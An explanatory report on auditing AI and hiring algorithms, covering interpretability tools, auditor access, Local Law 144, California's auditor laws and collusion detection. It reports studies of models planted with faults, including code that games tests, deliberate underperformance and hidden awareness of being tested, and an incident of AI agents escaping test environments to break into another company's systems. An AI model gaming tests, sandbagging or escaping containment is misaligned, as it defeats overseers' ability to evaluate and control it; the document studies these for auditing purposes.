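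White-box tools helped in some cases, though the averages don't show it. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret, raised this to 8 by drawing attention to features related to AI governance. An activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words, raised it to 14. Two of the black-box tools each raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped with that one, but when the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

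Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to use good evidence. For example, one model wrote code to pass specific tests without solving the task. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more skilled investigator might therefore learn more from the same tools. The agent also knew that every model had a planted behaviour, whereas a real auditor does not know whether there is anything to find and might mistake noise from a tool for a fault in a sound model.

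The black-box results do not justify relying on a public chat window, because text completion and prefilling require an interface that accepts raw text or a partly written answer, and the provider has to allow both. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

### When the model explains itself

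A white-box tool can appear useful in an experiment only because nobody asked the model the right question. To rule this out, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI agent saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with one tool's output, and had to predict the remaining 90.

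When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they did not, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and several other tools did not reliably help. The gradients tended to show which inputs drove the decision, while the other tools mostly showed which inputs were present and their values, which the agent could already see.

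Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can add. Let I be the information the tool supplies about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already has, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For the best possible use of that evidence:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

If I is 0.005, the gain cannot exceed √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. If an auditor has already read the application, a tool that only repeats the applicant's district adds no information, so it cannot improve the prediction.

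A test with biases closer to those in a fairness audit gave similarly mixed results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an agent that searched for biases planted in models for clinical use. All three white-box methods helped it find biases about race, but steering lowered its recovery score for biases about age by 0.21. Models that stated their bias more often were easier to catch with black-box tools alone (correlation of 0.79).

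Researchers planted the faults in these experiments through narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such faults may be easier to find than ones that develop across a model's whole training. Zhong and colleagues used a model with only two billion parameters. The results of these experiments are a reason to compare every white-box tool with a well-designed set of questions, but they do not show which will work better on the largest models.

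### The current limits of interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic reported that tracing these calculations captured only a fraction of what the model computed and took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. That is too slow for an auditor to examine a thousand résumés.

A newer approach, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translates activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must carry much of the information in the activation. Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude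 Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it believed it was being tested, although it had not written this. An auditor who read only the model's answers would have missed these cases. On an automated auditing benchmark, agents with the tool did better than those without it.

The tool is trained to produce descriptions that give a good reconstruction, rather than true ones, so a plausible description can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with other methods. They worked for the provider, whereas an external auditor would need its permission to run the tool on a closed model.

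In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding a model's mechanisms, which had proved difficult. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe that change as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

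Lindsey also suggests that auditors may need these tools more in future, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An auditor who reads the written reasoning may therefore see less of what led to an answer. More models may come to resemble the copies in Zhong and colleagues' experiment that gave no explanation, where white-box tools had a small advantage.

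### What data, code and documents add

Outside-the-box access, which covers data, code and documents, does not depend on these tools. Casper and colleagues argue that it helps auditors design better tests, find clues about likely problems, and trace problems to their source. For example, if the provider's own tests of the résumé tool covered sex but not age, the auditor would know to start with age.

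From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a welfare-fraud model to rank people on benefits by their estimated risk of breaking the rules, and investigated those with high scores. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its training data and published the results with *WIRED* in 2023. The model used 315 inputs and was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. Having the model allowed the journalists to run it on invented people and change their characteristics. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised the score.

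An auditor with black-box access to the model could have found those effects too, but the data and documents revealed problems that would have been hard to guess. Some inputs came from comments that caseworkers had written about people. The model could not process the comments themselves, so the city recorded only whether a comment existed, and praise had the same effect as criticism. The training data also included outcomes only for people the city had already investigated. An auditor who knew this could ask how the city had chosen them, and whether the model had learned to identify people who break the rules or people whom officials used to suspect.

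### Why publishing X's code was not enough

Code without data or a trained model is much less useful. In March 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code behind its recommendations. The accompanying documentation explained how the system ranked posts. A neural network predicted the probability that a user would respond to a post in each of several ways, and the system multiplied each probability by a fixed number and added up the results. The number was 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Leaving out the other responses:

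score = 0.5 × P(like) + 13.5 × P(reply)

A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.235. One with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply would score 0.43 and rank higher. This suggests testing whether the feed favours posts that provoke arguments. But Twitter did not publish the trained network or the data behind it, so outsiders could not calculate which posts would get a high predicted chance of a reply.

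Readers of the code also found labels that recorded whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Twitter said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and it removed them. Outsiders could not test this claim by running the full system with and without the labels.

X's ranking code had been public for more than a year and a half when Morosini and colleagues audited the platform in November 2024, but they still had to measure the feed with synthetic users. X published code for a newer ranking system in January 2026. For either release, an auditor would also need evidence that X's servers run the published code with the same settings.

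### Giving access without releasing the model

Providers have a legitimate reason to protect their models, because a leak could expose trade secrets or help people misuse a dangerous system. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks.

A remote interface can let the auditor compute gradients, change activations or fine-tune a copy of a model that stays on the provider's servers. In one proposed arrangement, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model with mock data, then submits them to run on the real model and data. The provider must choose carefully what the interface returns. If it shows that an activation is 2 and that its product with a weight is 6, the auditor can work out that the weight is 3. With enough such answers, the auditor could reconstruct parts of the model. A provider could use this risk as an excuse to refuse reasonable requests,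 so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes.

Alternatively, auditors can work in a secure room at the provider's offices, where they can examine the model more freely but cannot take it away. Casper and colleagues compare this to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Contracts can add confidentiality duties and penalties, as they do in financial auditing.

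Working on site does not guarantee access to the model. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The investigators could read what the agents had written but could not test whether a different instruction would have changed what the agents did. An access agreement should therefore name the model versions the auditor may run and the operations allowed, and require the provider to preserve those versions after an incident.

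### Legal routes to access

All these arrangements depend on the provider's consent unless the law requires access. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers more than the public data that X's terms had kept from researchers. Its fourth paragraph lets vetted researchers apply to a national regulator for a very large platform's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. If the regulator approves them, it sends the platform a request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would seriously threaten security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

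With internal data, an auditor could check findings from synthetic users against what real users saw. In the invented dieting-video audit, the platform's records could show how many real 15-year-olds watch such videos to the end. But the article gives researchers access to data, not a right to run the ranking model, so they may still be unable to test what a different version would have recommended. Regulators have a broader power to demand explanations of how a recommendation system works. The route to internal data opened only on 29 October 2025. Enforcement of the older duty to share public data led to the fine against X only in December of that year.

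For general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act gives the strongest powers to the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to establish whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Independent researchers cannot invoke these powers, but the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. After four months, it is too early to judge how much access the Commission will obtain, or whether those experts will be able to run their own tools on a model's internals.

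## Independence, reporting and enforcement

An auditor with full access to a model can still produce a misleading report if the provider controls the audit. Providers often pay for the audit, and they may also choose the auditor, set the questions and decide whether to publish the findings.

### How a provider can influence an audit

The simplest way to keep payment from influencing an audit is to fix the fee before anyone knows the result, as pymetrics did when it funded the 2020 audit of its own tool. But an auditor who reports a serious fault may still lose next year's contract. A regulator could avoid this by charging all providers a levy, paying auditors from it and assigning auditors at random, so that strict auditors would get as much work as lenient ones.

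A provider that chooses its auditor can also choose the audit method. In the example of drivers and clerks, the impact ratio was 0.90 for both jobs together and 0.60 for the clerical job alone. If one firm always pools jobs and another always tests them separately, the provider can hire the firm that pools them and pass without asking anyone to alter the figures.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells assessments of AI systems. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. An auditor who tested only how the résumé tool responds to names, for example, would miss the deduction for career breaks. Desai adds that a firm deserves particular scrutiny if it assesses controls it helped design.

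The right to publish matters even when every auditor is honest. A test of the résumé tool with 200 men and 200 women has about a 45% chance of finding a significant gap. If the provider commissions three such audits with different résumés, the chance that at least one finds no significant gap is 1 − 0.45³, or 91%. A provider that can suppress unfavorable reports will therefore usually have a favorable one to show. The contract should let the auditor publish without the provider's approval, after a short period in which the provider can point out errors and trade secrets. A public register of commissioned audits would also let readers notice when a report never appears.

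### A checklist for judging a report

| Item | What the auditor should state | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What the auditor could query, read or run, and whether the provider knew about the test | The auditor used a special interface and never compared it with the public one |
| Audit set | Where the inputs came from, who chose them and whom they leave out | The provider supplied the résumés, all from recent graduates |
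| Unit | Whether the figures cover one job, one employer or many together | A pooled ratio hides a gap in clerical jobs |
| Dates | When the test took place and what period the records cover | A new report relies on applications from four years ago |
| Versions | The model, prompt, settings and threshold tested | The provider replaced the model a week later |
| Uncertainty | Sample sizes, confidence intervals and the number of comparisons | A ratio of 0.82 rests on 60 applicants |
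| Untested matters | Groups, uses and risks outside the scope, with reasons | The auditor compared men and women but not age groups |
| Funding | Who paid, who chose the auditor, what other business they share and who could block publication | The auditor also advises the provider on its product |

Some of these omissions do more damage than others. If the auditor does not say who paid, the arithmetic may still be right, and a reader can check it against the published counts. If the auditor does not describe the audit set, readers cannot tell which applicants the ratio covers. Without a version number, the finding applies only to an unknown version of the system on the date of the test.

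Readers also need to know whether the auditor was competent. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand models and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who are used to examining a company's controls and evidence. She argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates or assess employees for promotion in the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, lists three main duties:

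- An independent auditor must test the tool every year, calculating selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity.
- The employer must post a summary of the latest results on its website.
- The employer must tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool, which characteristics the tool assesses, and how to request an alternative process or an accommodation.

None of these duties sets a minimum impact ratio. An employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaching them, although the figure might help someone suing under Title VII. The required comparisons also leave out age and disability.

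The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer that bases half of each decision on the résumé tool's score and half on a recruiter's rating could argue that the law does not apply, because the score does not outweigh the rating, even though a low score can still lead to a rejection.

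#### What employers posted

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The other employers may have broken the law, used no automated tool, or decided that their tool fell outside the definition. An outsider cannot tell which, because employers do not have to publish that decision. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing report does not establish a violation.

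Nearly all the posted audits gave impact ratios above 0.8. These ratios are a poor guide to hiring tools in general, because an employer with a low ratio has a reason to stop using the tool, or to conclude that the law does not cover it, rather than post the audit.

#### What the city missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

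The 17 are only possible violations, and DLA Piper does not say how many companies they involve. Still, two reviews of the same material should not differ this much. The Comptroller found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had complied.

The department also relied on complaints, many of which would not have reached it. When the Comptroller's auditors called the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools, 75% of their test calls went to the wrong place. A rejected applicant may also not know that a tool was involved, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying.

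Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but how much they deter employers depends on the chance of being caught. A 30-day violation could cost an employer $45,000. If the employer thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught, the expected fine is $450, probably much less than the price of an audit.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could help show how much weight a recruiter gives the score, which a posted summary does not include.

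By November 2026 the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale warns its clients to expect more aggressive enforcement under Sam Levine, who became commissioner that year after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm names algorithmic decision-making as one of his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Most of the other priorities it describes concern prices, fees and subscriptions. This is good evidence that the department has more capacity, but not that it now checks bias audits more accurately. Repeating the Comptroller's comparison on a new set of companies would test that directly. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

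### Whether publication changes systems

Local Law 144 relies partly on publicity, on the theory that companies will fix a problem once others can see it. The best-known evidence for this comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

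Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

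All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions and reduced their errors, while the two newly audited companies, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates close to those the first audit had found. This fits the claim that public naming prompted the improvements, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so the comparison does not show whether they had also improved. The named companies might have updated their products anyway, but then their largest gains would probably not have been in the group the audit had highlighted.

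The second audit also used the same photographs as the first. A company could have tuned its product to similar portraits without improving it as much for ordinary pictures. Meta's deletions in Japan similarly targeted the searches that regulators were likely to run.

Buolamwini and Gebru named companies and compared them on one test. Under Local Law 144, each employer posts a summary on its own website, often for a tool that another company built. Applicants have to find these summaries one at a time, which puts less public pressure on the companies that could change the tools.

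### California's plan to register auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that begin to regulate AI auditing as a profession in California. Senate Bill 813 creates the designation "independent verification organisation" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the application requirements, the criteria, and the procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its designation (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

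The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. A designated organisation may accept payment from that company at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. This is more permissive than Birhane and colleagues' definition of an external auditor, which excludes hired firms. The rule also does not address the prospect of repeat business, though the agency could do so in the detailed criteria.

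Each designated organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance and funding. It may redact trade secrets and security information if it describes and justifies the redactions. This annual report does not have to include audit findings, so an organisation could meet the duty even if all its reports on individual models stayed private.

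Audits are voluntary under Senate Bill 813. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the bill treats an audit performed to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive. This gives a developer that expects to be sued some reason to commission one.

Assembly Bill 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), unregistered people may not conduct "covered" audits from that date. According to a CalMatters digest, the bill bars auditors from auditing a company in which they have an interest and from taking a job with a company while auditing it, and it protects whistleblowers at auditing firms. Violations could lead to removal from the registry and referral to the state's attorney general.

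Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The work of outside researchers who run paired tests or synthetic users on their own initiative probably does not fit that definition. If California later interpreted the definition more broadly, the registry could exclude the researchers who depend least on the companies they study.

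#### The arguments over accreditation

Supporters compare AI audits with financial ones. According to Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition told a hearing on an earlier draft of Assembly Bill 1405 that business could not function without audited accounts and that registered auditors could bring similar confidence to AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee saw the registry as a way for the state to identify reliable auditors in case a future law made audits compulsory. A registry also lets the state penalize auditors, who lose work if they lose their registration.

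The California Chamber of Commerce replied that the bill was "premature". Financial auditors work to agreed standards, but the Chamber argued that no objective standards yet exist for judging AI auditors, so a registry would lend credibility to poor work. The objection is serious because residents might reasonably take a listing as a sign of quality. The timetable partly addresses it, since the agency must publish criteria for designated organisations a year before the registry is due. But those criteria apply to designation, and an auditor could be registered without being designated.

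The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. Desai favours accreditation but warns that the process could become too expensive for smaller developers.

### The White House accord

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote Senate Bill 813, presented it as a response to inaction in Washington (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Twenty days after Governor Newsom signed the bill, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI.

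Under the accord summarised in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, such as hacking. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each assess whether this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the findings and make sure the problems are fixed.

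The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord gives no public body the power to demand access to a model, as the European Commission can.

On 3 December the White House published dates for the commitments. By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

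Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her firm would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the omission. Another problem is that each company writes its own standards. If a company decides to review 1% of its models' actions for signs of hacking, an auditor could truthfully confirm that the review works as designed, even though the review would miss most isolated incidents.

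More requirements may follow. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### Detecting auditors who collude with a provider

Rules on auditor independence work only if someone can detect violations. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (October 2026) proposes a statistical method for audits that several organisations carry out together. Hospitals or employers might each hold a small set of realistic inputs that privacy law prevents them from sharing. Each can query the model with its own inputs and send the others only four counts: how many people it tested in each of two groups, and how many in each received the favourable decision. The auditors add up the counts and calculate one demographic parity gap from the totals.

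Adding the auditors' counts gives the same result as a single audit of all the inputs, but one dishonest auditor can distort the result. Suppose the honest auditors test 200 men and 200 women, of whom 60 and 44 pass, a gap of 8 percentage points. A colluding auditor claims to have tested 23 more women, all of whom passed. The combined count for women becomes 67 of 223, or 30%, which matches the rate for men and hides the gap. The other auditors cannot check the claim because they never see the inputs.

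Discarding unusual results would also exclude those of honest employers with unusual applicants, so the proposed system, Auditopus, instead compares each auditor's results with its own earlier ones. Each auditor makes a fixed number of queries per round. An honest auditor draws at random from the same inputs every time, so its rates stay fairly stable. A colluder who keeps adjusting its counts to cancel out everyone else's will be less consistent, and the honest auditors give its figures less weight.

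The researchers tested the system with two language models and two datasets. It reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% on average compared with no defence. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no model with a moderate or large gap passed as fair. Verdicts on models close to the limit were harder to protect, because a small distortion can reverse them.

These results depend on assumptions that a determined provider might defeat. A colluder who invented one set of rates and repeated it in every round could be harder to spot, although the fixed number of queries would limit the colluder's influence. The researchers also assume that the provider answers the auditors' queries as it answers everyone else's, and that colluders do not coordinate, but a provider that had recruited several auditors could easily give them a common plan.
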